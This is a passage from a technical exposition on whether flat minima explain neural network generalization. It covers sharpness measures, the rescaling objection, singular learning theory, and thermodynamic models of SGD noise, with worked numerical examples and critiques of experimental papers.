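- **The log-determinant**, or sum of the logarithms of the curvatures. It determines the volume of a quadratic bowl and appears in the Gaussian code length.
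- **The volume** of the region where the loss is within ε of the minimum. This needs no assumption about the shape of the valley.

The table compares three quadratic bowls with two weights each. The last column gives the area in which the loss is at most 0.01 above the minimum, which equals 0.02π/√(det H).

| Curvatures | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Determinant | Low-loss area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
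| 2 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.031 |
| 3 and 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.051 |
| 100 and 0.01 | 100 | 100.01 | 1 | 0.063 |

The top bowl is the flattest by largest eigenvalue, the middle one by trace, and the bottom one by determinant and area. The coding argument supports only the ranking by determinant and area, because the number of bits depends on the volume. The experiments that made flatness popular mostly measured something closer to the largest eigenvalue.

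### Large batches and sharp minima

*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) reports the best known of these experiments. Practitioners had noticed that networks trained with large batches often do worse on new data. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10% of the training set. They used Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, and trained until the loss stopped improving.

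They then searched for the highest loss in a small box around the final weights, in which each weight wᵢ could move by up to 0.001(|wᵢ| + 1). They defined sharpness as the rise from the original loss to this highest loss, as a percentage of 1 plus the original loss. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Network and dataset | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
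|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

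Large batches led to sharper minima and lower test accuracy in all six cases, although average training accuracy was above 98% throughout. The loss rose steeply only in a small subspace, about 5% of all directions. Keskar and colleagues suggested that the noise of small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima.

The increases in sharpness don't match the drops in accuracy well in size. On MNIST, sharpness rose by a factor of 167 and accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. For the shallow CIFAR-100 network, sharpness rose by a factor of 9 and accuracy fell by 3 points, though sharpness values for different networks may not be comparable. Keskar and colleagues also tried remedies for large-batch training, such as randomly altering the training images. These narrowed the gap in test accuracy, but the minima remained relatively sharp.

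Later experiments showed that large batches needn't generalize worse. Hoffer and colleagues tested this in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), mostly with a 44-layer image network. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that they found the gap in generalization comes from the small number of weight updates and disappears with enough of them. With 50,000 images, an epoch has about 195 updates for batches of 256 but 10 for batches of 5,000. The survey reports that Goyal and colleagues trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy. They raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, which leaves the noise level D roughly unchanged, so their result doesn't rule out that noise helps.

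### The rescaling objection

In 2017, Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Sharp minima can generalize for deep nets*. They pointed out that one can change the sharpness of a minimum without changing the function the network computes.

Two weights are enough to see this. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and should output 1 when the input is 1. With the squared error, the loss is

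U = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss, and the network returns its input unchanged at both. At any point with zero loss, one curvature is 0 and the other is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Increasing both weights by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.022 at the first point and by 0.52 at the second.

The same rescaling works for every hidden ReLU neuron. Multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the output unchanged, but a large α can make the minimum arbitrarily sharp. A sharp minimum can therefore generalize as well as a flat one. Rescaling can't make the minimum in the two-weight example arbitrarily flat, however, because w₁² + w₂² is never less than 2 when w₁w₂ = 1. The objection doesn't rule out that a network generalizes well if some rescaled version of it is flat.

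Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's box has an area of 0.01 at both points. If the output may change by up to 0.1, each weight can move by 0.05 in either direction at (1, 1), while at (10, 0.1) the first can move by 0.5 and the second by 0.005. The areas are equal only because the hidden neuron has as many incoming as outgoing weights. With 100 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, multiplying the incoming weights by α and dividing the outgoing weights by α would multiply the volume by α⁹⁰.

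### Measures that ignore rescaling

In 2021, Kwon and colleagues proposed adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move by a fixed fraction of its size instead of a fixed distance. If both weights in the example can change by up to 10%, the highest loss is ½(1.1 × 1.1 − 1)², or 0.022, at both points. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that the main rescalings in modern image networks also leave this measure unchanged, though for some of them this is only approximately true.

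Adaptive sharpness still depends on how confident a classifier is. For the one-weight classifier from the first section, which gives "dog" the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), the curvature is p(1 − p) and the adaptive sharpness is w²p(1 − p). The adaptive sharpness is 0.42 for w = 2 and 0.0045 for w = 10, although both classifiers make the same decision on every photo. Dividing the network's output scores by their standard deviation before computing the loss can remove this effect.

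A harder problem is that several flatness measures give conflicting results even though rescaling doesn't affect them. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this for a simple network whose prediction is a weighted sum of its inputs, where each coefficient βᵢ is the product of two weights. They derive formulas for these measures at zero-loss minima when the inputs are uncorrelated. The table applies three of these formulas to two sets of coefficients.

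| Adaptive measure | Formula | β = (1, 0, 0, 0) | β = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in loss, balanced scaling | Σ\|βᵢ\| | 1 | 2 |
| Average rise in loss, scaling by weight size | Σβᵢ² | 1 | 1 |
| Largest rise in loss, balanced scaling | max \|βᵢ\| | 1 | 0.5 |

"Balanced scaling" sets the size of each change from the ratio of the two weights in a product. If only a few inputs matter, a small Σ|βᵢ| is a good sign. If all of them matter about equally, a small maximum |βᵢ| is a better one. The right measure therefore depends on the data, and nobody knows which one suits photographs or text. Even when Andriushchenko and colleagues used the right measure for a task with few relevant inputs, its rank correlation with test loss was only about 0.8.

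#### Fisher-based sharpness

Another way to remove the effect of rescaling is to measure the curvature of the loss relative to the Fisher matrix F. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, define sharpness as tr(F⁻¹H), where H is the Hessian of the loss. Rescaling changes F and H in the same way, so its effect on the trace cancels.

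The definition requires F to have an inverse, but the rescaling symmetry rules this out. Moving along the valley from (1, 1) towards (10, 0.1) doesn't change the output, so F is zero in that direction. Even when the inverse exists, the measure may not reflect the valley's width. If H equals F, as it does under the ideal conditions that Zantedeschi and Muthuraman describe, F⁻¹H is the identity matrix and its trace is the number of weights. The paper also has a PAC-Bayes bound that is supposed to grow with sharpness, but the printed formula has sharpness in the denominator, so the bound falls as sharpness grows.

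For their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues estimated only the diagonals of the matrices and added a small constant to the Fisher entries to avoid dividing by zero. They trained small networks with SGD at a learning rate of 0.01.

| Dataset | Batch size | Fisher-based sharpness | Trace of H | Ratio | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32 | 388 | 0.8 | 485 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 128 | 12,285 | 24.6 | 499 | 98.1% |
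| MNIST | 512 | 71,656 | 143.7 | 499 | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 128,412 | 299.0 | 429 | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 386,247 | 825.7 | 468 | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 802,797 | 1,658.8 | 484 | 76.6% |

The ratio hardly varies across these networks, so the new measure ranks them exactly as the trace does. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that the new measure tracks generalization better than the trace. The ratio may be steady because the added constant was larger than most of the Fisher entries. That constant also breaks the invariance because it doesn't change when the weights do. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the invariance is only approximate in practice.

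### Does sharpness predict test error?

Much of the evidence that flatter minima generalize better came from convolutional networks on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the claim on larger and newer networks, comparing only networks with the same architecture and training data. They measured the rank correlation τ between sharpness and test error, which is the share of pairs in which the sharper network has the higher test error, minus the share in which it has the lower one.

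They mainly used adaptive sharpness, measured by the highest loss within reach. For the image networks, each weight could change by up to 0.2%. The tests covered three groups of models:

- **Vision transformers.** These 56 image networks use the same architecture as language models. Training on ImageNet with different settings gave test errors between 21.8% and 37.2%. The correlation with sharpness was close to zero or negative.
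- **CLIP.** This network first learned from a much larger collection of images than ImageNet. Among 72 versions, nearly all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet, sharpness didn't predict ImageNet error. On sketches and other unusual images, the flatter versions did consistently worse.
- **BERT.** Fifty copies of this language model learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with only the random seed varying. On one set of difficult sentences their error ranged from 45% to 95%, but τ was never above 0.04.

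The ImageNet networks hadn't fitted their training data completely, so the measurements may have reflected the slope of the loss as well as its curvature. To check this, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. Among convolutional networks trained with the same image alterations, sharper ones had higher test errors. Across all the convolutional networks, however, τ was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the researchers normalized the output scores. For the transformers it was −0.68 without normalization, which means that the flatter network did worse in 84% of pairs. Twelve definitions of sharpness led to similar conclusions.

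The learning rate may explain much of this pattern. Higher learning rates generally went with flatter minima. When a high learning rate helps a network, as it can with convolutional networks trained from scratch, flat minima appear to generalize better. A high learning rate during fine-tuning can damage the useful features that CLIP learned earlier, and then flat minima appear to generalize worse.

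Ahmed and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results also fit this explanation. Of their four learning rates, 0.1 gave the lowest sharpness and the lowest accuracy (61%, compared with 81% at 0.01). They attribute the poor accuracy to unstable training.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method designed to find flat minima, has improved test accuracy on many tasks, which is some evidence that flatness helps generalization. But SAM could help for other reasons, and its success doesn't make sharpness a reliable way to compare networks trained in different ways.

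### Volume without curvature

The two-weight network causes another problem for the log-determinant. One of its curvatures is zero, so the determinant is zero and the formula for a quadratic bowl gives an infinite area. The actual low-loss region is a curved strip, whose area is finite if the weights have a limited range. Zero curvature also doesn't imply a flat direction. For example, the loss w⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum but rises on both sides.

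Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, handles such cases by asking how quickly the low-loss volume shrinks. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights near a minimum whose loss is at most ε above it. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, not the width of the pre-distribution as in earlier sections, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. For the loss w², the low-loss region runs from −√ε to √ε, so its length shrinks as ε^(1/2). For w⁴, the length shrinks more slowly, as ε^(1/4).

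Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turn λ into a code length. Their argument has three steps:

1. The sender and receiver agree on a code in which a function is cheaper to send if more weight settings compute it to within ε. Sending it takes about ln(V_total/V(ε)) nats, where V_total is the volume of all permitted weights. This is also the KL divergence between a uniform post-distribution over the low-loss region and a uniform pre-distribution over all weights.
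2. An error of ε per example adds about nε nats to the code for the labels. At ε = 1/n this is 1 nat, so greater precision would lengthen the code for the weights and save almost nothing.
3. With ε = 1/n, the weights cost λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n nats, plus a term that stays bounded as n grows.

The table gives the part of the cost that grows with n for 10,000 examples.

| Loss | λ | m | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
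| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 4.6 nats |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 2.3 nats |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 9.2 nats |
| ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² | 1/2 | 1 | 4.6 nats |
| ½(w₁w₂)², at the origin | 1/2 | 2 | 2.4 nats |

The last two rows are for the same network with different targets. When the target is 0 instead of 1, two valleys cross at the origin, and the larger low-loss region gives the solution a shorter description.

If all k curvatures are positive, λ is k/2. For the small Inception network from the random-label study, the leading term would then be 8.9 million nats with 50,000 examples, while the random labels contain only 115,000 nats. The leading term would be smaller than the label information only if λ were below about 10,600, or 0.6% of the number of weights. These comparisons are rough because the formula applies as the number of examples grows without limit and the network stays fixed.

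Rescaling the two-weight network changes the constant c near a point but not the exponent λ, which is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). However, λ also does not reflect ordinary differences in curvature. A weight with curvature 100 takes 2.3 nats more to describe than one with curvature 1, although λ is ½ for both. With 10,000 examples, those 2.3 nats are half the leading term.

The theory also predicts that the best solution changes with the amount of data. The total code length at a minimum is about nU + λ ln n. Suppose one minimum has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 50. The simpler one gives the shorter code up to about 43,000 examples, and the more accurate one does after that. Bayesian learning, which averages predictions over all weights according to how well they fit, similarly shifts from simpler to more accurate solutions as n grows. Its average excess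 error on new data is also about λ/n. Urdshals and colleagues note that researchers have observed similar transitions during SGD training, but no comparable theory explains them.

### Estimating the learning coefficient

Measuring V(ε) directly is impractical for a large network, so researchers estimate λ from the loss at random points near the trained weights w*. They draw weights w with a probability proportional to

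exp(−tU(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²)

and compute

λ̂ = t (average loss − U(w*))

The number t controls how strongly the samples concentrate at low losses, and γ keeps them close to w*. Without the γ term, the average excess loss is 1/(2t) for w² and 1/(4t) for w⁴, so λ̂ is exactly ½ and ¼, respectively.

Urdshals and colleagues sampled with noisy gradient steps, using t = 30 and γ = 300, and at these values the γ term has a large effect. In a quadratic bowl, even with perfect sampling, each direction with curvature h would contribute ½h/(h + 10) to the estimate instead of ½. For the loss w², the contribution would be 0.083. In the two-weight network, the estimate would be about 0.08 at (1, 1) and 0.45 at (10, 0.1), so rescaling the weights changes the estimate even though it does not change the true λ.

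This may partly explain why the estimates are only in the hundreds for language models with millions to billions of weights. Urdshals and colleagues consider these values unrealistic. They add that the results change with t, that the value recommended by theory made the estimates unstable, and that existing proofs don't guarantee accurate sampling in all neural networks. The method does work for deep linear networks, where the true λ is known. For language models, Urdshals and colleagues use the same settings throughout a model's training and rely only on comparisons between its checkpoints.

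### A test against compression

If λ measures the information in the weights, models with a higher λ should be harder to compress. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, using versions saved between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number that kept the rise in loss below 0.5 nats per token. (A rise of 0.5 divides the typical probability of the correct token by 1.65.)

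The number of values needed rose with the estimated λ. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, a straight line explained at least 98% of the variation for each model. But the estimated λ also rose with training time in most of the models, and plotting the number of values against training steps gave similar curves, so any other quantity that grows steadily during training could fit about as well.

The theoretical link to rounding is also loose. Urdshals and colleagues derive that each of the k weights needs about (λ/k) log₂(1/ε) bits. For the largest model, with ε = 0.5 and λ in the hundreds, this is less than a millionth of a bit per weight. The formula also predicts that the number of bits rises linearly with λ, but the straight lines were fitted to the number of values, which doubles with every bit. Both can look linear over a narrow range.

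The derivation also compares only volumes. Rounding is safe if a small cube around the weights fits inside the low-loss region, but a region can have enough volume and still be too narrow for the cube. For example, a strip 1 long and 0.02 wide has about the same area as a square with sides of 0.14, but the square is about seven times too wide to fit inside the strip.

Other ways of damaging the models gave mixed results. Weight matrices were mostly harder to replace with products of smaller ones when λ was higher, though the trend levelled off late in training for the largest model. Models with a higher λ generally tolerated less random noise when it was proportional to each weight, as expected. The pattern was less clear when the noise was the same size in every weight, probably because the weights changed in size during training. A test that separates λ from training time would need models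 trained for equally long but with different λ.

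## SGD noise as a temperature

The usual explanation for why SGD would end up in a flat minimum comes from statistical physics. It treats the weights as a particle that the loss pulls downhill while the random batches shake it, with the noise level D = ησ²/(2B) as the temperature. Such a particle spends most of its time in wide valleys because they have more volume.

### The diffusion model

For small steps, SGD roughly follows the equation

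dw = −∇U dt + √(2D) dW

where W is Brownian motion, a random motion whose variance in each direction grows in proportion to time. Each step of SGD counts as η units of time, so 1,000 steps at η = 0.05 last 50 units.

Imagine a huge number of training runs that differ only in their random batches, and let ρ(w) be the density of runs at the weights w. The slope of the loss carries runs downhill, which gives a flow of −ρ∇U. The noise spreads them from crowded regions to emptier ones, which gives a flow of −D∇ρ. At equilibrium the two flows cancel everywhere:

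ρ∇U + D∇ρ = 0

Dividing by ρ gives ∇ ln ρ = −∇U/D, and therefore

ρ(w) = exp(−U(w)/D)/Z

where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With D = 0.002, weights whose loss is 0.01 higher are e⁵, or about 148, times less likely. In a quadratic valley, ρ is a bell curve with variance D/h in a direction with curvature h, which matches the jitter in the two-weight bowl of the first section.

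### Two equally deep valleys

A valley's total probability depends on its width as well as its depth. For a quadratic valley with lowest loss U₀ and curvatures h₁, …, h_k, it is proportional to

exp(−U₀/D) · √(2πD/h₁) · … · √(2πD/h_k)

Suppose two valleys are equally deep, but one has 100 times the curvature in ten directions. The sharper valley is then ten times narrower in each of them, so it holds 10¹⁰ times less probability. The two would hold equal probability if the sharper valley's lowest point were ln(10¹⁰) · D, or about 23D, below the other's. This difference is 0.046 nats for D = 0.002 and 0.0046 nats for a tenth of that noise, and as D approaches zero, only depth matters.

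Physicists describe this trade-off with the free energy. For any distribution Q over the weights, it is

F(Q) = E[U(w)] − D S(Q)

where S(Q) is the entropy of Q in nats. F(Q) equals D KL(Q ‖ ρ) plus a constant, so the equilibrium distribution ρ has the lowest free energy of all. In the example, the average loss is the same in both valleys. Noise raises it by D/2 for every curved direction, whatever the curvature, because a sharper direction also confines the weights more tightly. The valleys differ only in entropy, which is 10 ln 10, or 23 nats, lower in the sharp one.

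C_β, in which β multiplies the information in the weights, has the same form. With a uniform pre-distribution, C_β/n equals the free energy at D = β/n, up to an additive constant. Bayesian learning (β = 1) with n = 50,000 examples would correspond to D = 0.00002.

The D/2 rule also limits the temperature at which a large network can keep its loss low. If all 1.65 million weights of the small Inception network were curved directions, keeping the average rise in loss to 0.1 nats would require a D of about 0.00000012. At that temperature, making every direction 1% sharper would have the same effect on a valley's probability as raising its loss by 0.001 nats.

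### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes small steps, Gaussian noise that is equally strong in all directions, and enough time to reach equilibrium. Real training violates each of these assumptions to some extent.

**Small steps.** Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, review a correction for steps of finite size. Gradient descent with learning rate η behaves approximately like infinitely small steps on a modified loss:

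U + (η/4) ‖∇U‖²

For a curvature of 10 and η = 0.05, this modified loss has a curvature of 12.5, already about 10% below the 13.9 that reproduces the steps exactly. For SGD, the average squared length of the batch gradients replaces the squared length of the full gradient. This adds η tr(Σ)/(4B) to the modified loss, where Σ is the covariance of the single-example gradients. The added term penalizes parameters at which the gradients differ between examples.

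A batch gradient averages over many examples, so its noise tends to be Gaussian. Rare examples can break this pattern, such as a mislabelled cat image that appears once in a thousand steps. In a direction with curvature 0.1, the effect of a push on the weights largely fades after about 200 steps at a learning rate of η = 0.05. If the cat image is the main source of noise in that direction, the weights receive an occasional jolt and then recover, instead of fluctuating continually as they would in Brownian motion.

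**Equal noise in all directions.** Σ comes from n examples, so its rank is at most n − 1. For the small Inception network, at least 97% of the directions in weight space therefore have no noise at any given point. Where there is noise, it tends to be stronger in sharper directions. Under the ideal conditions from the first section, Σ equals the Hessian H. The variance of the jitter is proportional to the noise strength divided by the curvature, so when Σ equals H, the variance is the same in every direction. In the bowl with curvatures 10 and 0.1, the weights would form a round cloud instead of one that is ten times wider in the shallow direction. The factor of 10¹⁰ in the two-valley example no longer follows, because it relied on the cloud being narrower where the valley is sharper.

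Ahmed and colleagues report that the gradient noise in their networks was close to proportional to the Fisher matrix, but the constant of proportionality was not η/B, as they had assumed. That constant can't be right in general, because the covariance of a batch gradient at fixed weights doesn't depend on the learning rate η.

The temperature analogy requires enough training time for the weights to settle. In a direction with curvature h, the distance from the minimum halves about every 0.69/(ηh) steps. At η = 0.05, this takes 139 steps for a curvature of 0.1 but 139,000 steps for a curvature of 0.0001, which is 139 epochs on 50,000 examples with batches of 50. The weights never settle along directions with no curvature unless something else, such as weight decay, confines them. Crossing a barrier into another valley can take far longer.

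### Uneven noise and circulation

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, study how the equilibrium changes when the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. They set the temperature to T = η/(2B) and describe the noise strength in each direction with a matrix Σ. They assume that the distribution of weights eventually stops changing, and they define a new function Φ, the potential, by writing this final distribution as exp(−Φ/T)/Z. Under this assumption, SGD steadily lowers the free energy E[Φ] − T S until it reaches the final distribution.

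This result is partly true by definition, because Φ is defined from the final distribution. The more informative result is that Φ equals the loss only if the noise is equally strong in all directions. In the bowl with Σ = H, for example, Φ is ½(w₁² + w₂²), which has circular contours, unlike the loss. In more complicated landscapes, Φ and the loss can also have minima in different places, so the most likely weights need not minimize the training loss.

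A distribution can also stay the same while the weights keep circulating within it, as water can swirl in a bowl without changing its level. For example, if a valley has curvatures 3 and 1, and the noise on the two weights is equally strong with a correlation of 0.8, the average drift at η = 0.05 would carry the weights once around the bottom in about 130 steps. This would be hard to see in a single run, because its position stays correlated for only about 20 steps. Uneven noise doesn't always cause circulation, though Chaudhari and Soatto present circulation as its consequence. A quadratic valley has no circulation if the noise is strongest along one of the valley's axes, as it is when Σ = H.

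They found that the noise is uneven. In small networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rank of Σ was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights, and its eigenvalues changed little between 20% of the way through training and the end.

The evidence for circulation is less direct. Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network on digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels for 100,000 epochs and recorded the weights after each epoch. The changes in the weights had slow, wave-like components, and the weights remained correlated over long periods. That rules out plain Brownian motion, but slow movement along nearly flat directions would also produce long correlations. Their most striking illustration shows a particle circling the saddle point between two valleys, but they added the rotating force by hand, and such a force cannot be the gradient of any loss function.

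They also suggest that circulation is crucial for good generalization, because small batches and high learning rates increase circulation and improve generalization. But these settings also change the temperature, the largest stable curvature and the finite-step correction, and any of these changes could explain the better generalization.

### Measuring the temperature

One can also measure the temperature instead of calculating it from the learning rate and batch size. If training minimizes a free energy U − TS, where U is now the average loss, a slight change in the learning rate must change U by T times the change in the entropy S. This gives

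T = dU/dS

In a quadratic valley with k directions and equal noise in each, U is kD/2 and S is (k/2) ln D, both up to an additive constant, so dU/dS is D.

Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, applied this to image networks whose output depends only on the direction of the weight vector, and kept the vector's length at 1. They tried 28 learning rates from 0.00001 to 1, with a batch size of 128. On CIFAR-10, each run of their four-layer network took 1.6 million steps, or about 4,100 epochs. They estimated the entropy from the distances between 1,000 weight vectors from the same run. This estimate is rough because the weight vectors have so many dimensions, though a constant error would cancel in dS.

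One experiment compared a narrow network, which could not fit all the training images, with one eight times as wide. In the narrow network, loss, entropy and temperature all increased with the learning rate, though at the lowest learning rates even 1.6 million steps weren't enough to reach a stable loss. The wide network behaved similarly at moderate learning rates, but at low ones its loss and entropy kept falling and the measured temperature fell towards zero. This would not happen if the temperature were simply proportional to the learning rate.

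The noise disappears in the wide network because the network can fit every example at once. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight w. In half the examples the input and target are both 1, and in the other half they are both 3. At w = 1 the error is zero on every example, so every gradient is zero, leaving no noise. With a batch size of 1 and η = 0.05, each step multiplies the distance from w = 1 by 0.95 or 0.55, depending on the example. SGD therefore converges to w = 1 exactly, as if the temperature were zero. If no single w fit every example, the gradients could not all be zero at once and w would keep fluctuating.

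The wide network matched this ideal case only approximately. In the ideal case, the gradients of single batches shrink at the same rate as the full gradient near the minimum. With all 50,000 training images, they shrank more slowly, roughly as the full gradient to the power of 0.78. With fewer images, the exponent approached 1, as expected for a network that can fit its training data more easily.

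These experiments are a fairly weak test of free-energy minimization. For each learning rate, Sadrtdinov and colleagues choose T so that the resulting distribution has the lowest free energy, but they compare it only with the distributions from their other learning rates. Such a T exists, and increases with the learning rate, whenever loss rises faster and faster as entropy increases, and other theories could predict the same curve.

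#### Networks as an ideal gas

The length of the weight vector is free to change in ordinary training. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described...*, studied what happens then. They again assume that only the direction of the weights affects the output, as normalization layers ensure for many weights in modern networks. The temperature depends on two opposing effects:

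1. Every gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector, since changing its length r doesn't change the loss. A perpendicular step always makes the vector longer. With d weights, noise adds about η²σ²(d − 1)/r² to r² per step, where σ² is now the variance of the batch noise at r = 1.
2. Weight decay of strength κ shortens the vector, which removes about 2ηκr² per step.
3. The two balance when r⁴ = ησ²(d − 1)/(2κ).
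4. A step of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one, so the temperature for the direction of the weights is ησ²/(2r²). At the balance point it equals √(ηκσ²/(2(d − 1))).

Doubling this temperature therefore requires quadrupling either the learning rate or the weight decay. With κ as the pressure and r²/2 as the volume, the balance has the same form as the ideal gas law, in which pressure times volume is proportional to temperature.

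The researchers trained a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at various settings. The length of the weight vector was close to the theory's prediction except at large learning rates and weight decays. The theory also predicts that doubling the learning rate and halving the weight decay raises entropy by about 15,100 nats. The measured entropies satisfied the relation behind this prediction to within about 3%.

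This relation follows from simpler facts than the thermodynamic view, though Sadrtdinov and colleagues regard it as strong support for that view. Doubling η and halving κ leaves their product unchanged, so the temperature and the distribution of directions stay the same. The weight vector becomes √2 times longer, and scaling a distribution in d − 1 dimensions by √2 adds ½(d − 1) ln 2 nats to its entropy, which is the predicted 15,100. The test confirms the formula for the length but provides little evidence about whether training minimizes a free energy. The theory also treats σ² as constant, but it varied in the experiments. At the strongest weight decay, the temperature even fell as the learning rate rose over part of its range.

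### Does SGD seek flatness?

In the diffusion model, SGD tends to end up in flat valleys because they are larger. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) argues that SGD instead tends toward regions where gradient fluctuations are small, and that these regions aren't always flat.

At a minimum the full gradient is zero, so the correction in the modified loss for finite steps reduces to η tr(Σ)/(4B). Among equally good minima, the modified loss is therefore lowest where the gradients of single examples vary least. If the noise were equally strong everywhere, as in the simple diffusion model, this term would be the same at every minimum.

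A small linear network shows how fluctuation and sharpness can come apart. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and it should reproduce its inputs, which are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Let neuron i receive input i with weight aᵢ and pass it to output i with weight 1/aᵢ, so that the network is correct for any a₁ and a₂. The labels contain random errors with variances v₁ and v₂. For a squared-error loss, the sharpness (the trace of the Hessian) is

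2(a₁² + a₂² + 1/a₁² + 1/a₂²)

and the average squared length of a single example's gradient is

(v₁ + v₂)(a₁² + a₂²) + 2(v₁/a₁² + v₂/a₂²)

The sharpness is lowest when both aᵢ are 1. The fluctuation is lowest when aᵢ⁴ = 2vᵢ/(v₁ + v₂).

| Label-noise variances | Solution | First-layer weights | Second-layer weights | Gradient fluctuation | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Flattest, also least fluctuation | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 8 | 8 |
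| 1 and 0.01 | Flattest | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 4.04 | 8 |
| 1 and 0.01 | Least fluctuation | 1.19 and 0.38 | 0.84 and 2.67 | 3.13 | 18.7 |

With the two labels equally noisy, the solution with the least fluctuation is also the flattest. When the second label is much cleaner than the first, minimizing the fluctuation more than doubles the sharpness. This happens because the gradient for a second-layer weight is the output error times the hidden neuron's activity, so errors in the noisy label disturb the weights from both hidden neurons. Reducing the second neuron's activity reduces this disturbance, but its connection to the clean output then has to be stronger, which makes the minimum sharper. Xu and colleagues obtain the same sharpness values from a general formula for linear networks of any depth. As the label noise becomes more unequal, the sharpness can grow without limit.

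Their theory also explains why training flattens the landscape in some experiments and sharpens it in others. In the linear model, the final sharpness doesn't depend on the initial weights, so training increases the sharpness if it starts below this final value and decreases it if it starts above.

In experiments, sharpness rose as label noise became more unequal, both in linear networks and in small nonlinear ones, including transformers. When the researchers switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch training partway through, the sharpening stopped, which supports the claim that batch noise caused it. They suggest the same effect could occur in language models, because words such as "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs, but they don't test this on a large model.

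The exact result concerns the minima of the modified loss in the limit of small learning rates. The theory assumes without proof that SGD minimizes this loss, and it doesn't predict how long that would take. The effect also depends on errors that remain at the end of training. If a network fits every label exactly, as the Inception network nearly did with random labels, the gradient fluctuations vanish at every such solution, and the theory no longer predicts a bias toward any of them.

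### Training without noise

Geiping and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-10 at every step can generalize about as well as one trained with SGD, which suggests that noise is not essential for good generalization. With standard settings, this full-batch training led to a sharp minimum and poor accuracy. With more steps, a limit on the length of the gradient (gradient clipping) and an explicit regularization penalty, it reached 95.68% validation accuracy, comparable to a strong SGD baseline. Those runs still altered the training images at random, but full-batch training also reached over 95% without random alterations.

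So batch noise isn't necessary for good generalization, at least for this network and dataset. Its effects may still matter. Geiping and colleagues motivate the explicit penalty with the correction term for SGD, which discourages large gradients on individual batches. Their method replaces this automatic effect of SGD but takes much more computation, because an epoch has 391 updates with batches of 128 and only one with the full dataset.

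Drawing weights at random until the loss is low enough also favours large regions, even though it involves no gradients or gradient noise. In the two-valley example, this search would find the flat valley 10¹⁰ times as often as the sharp one, because the valleys' low-loss volumes differ by the same factor as their probabilities in the diffusion model. A preference for flat minima is therefore not by itself evidence that SGD has reached thermal equilibrium.

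#### The edge of stability

Full-batch training avoids sharp minima in another way. In a quadratic valley, gradient descent diverges if the curvature exceeds 2/η. During full-batch training, the largest curvature often rises until it reaches about 2/η and then stays close to it. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

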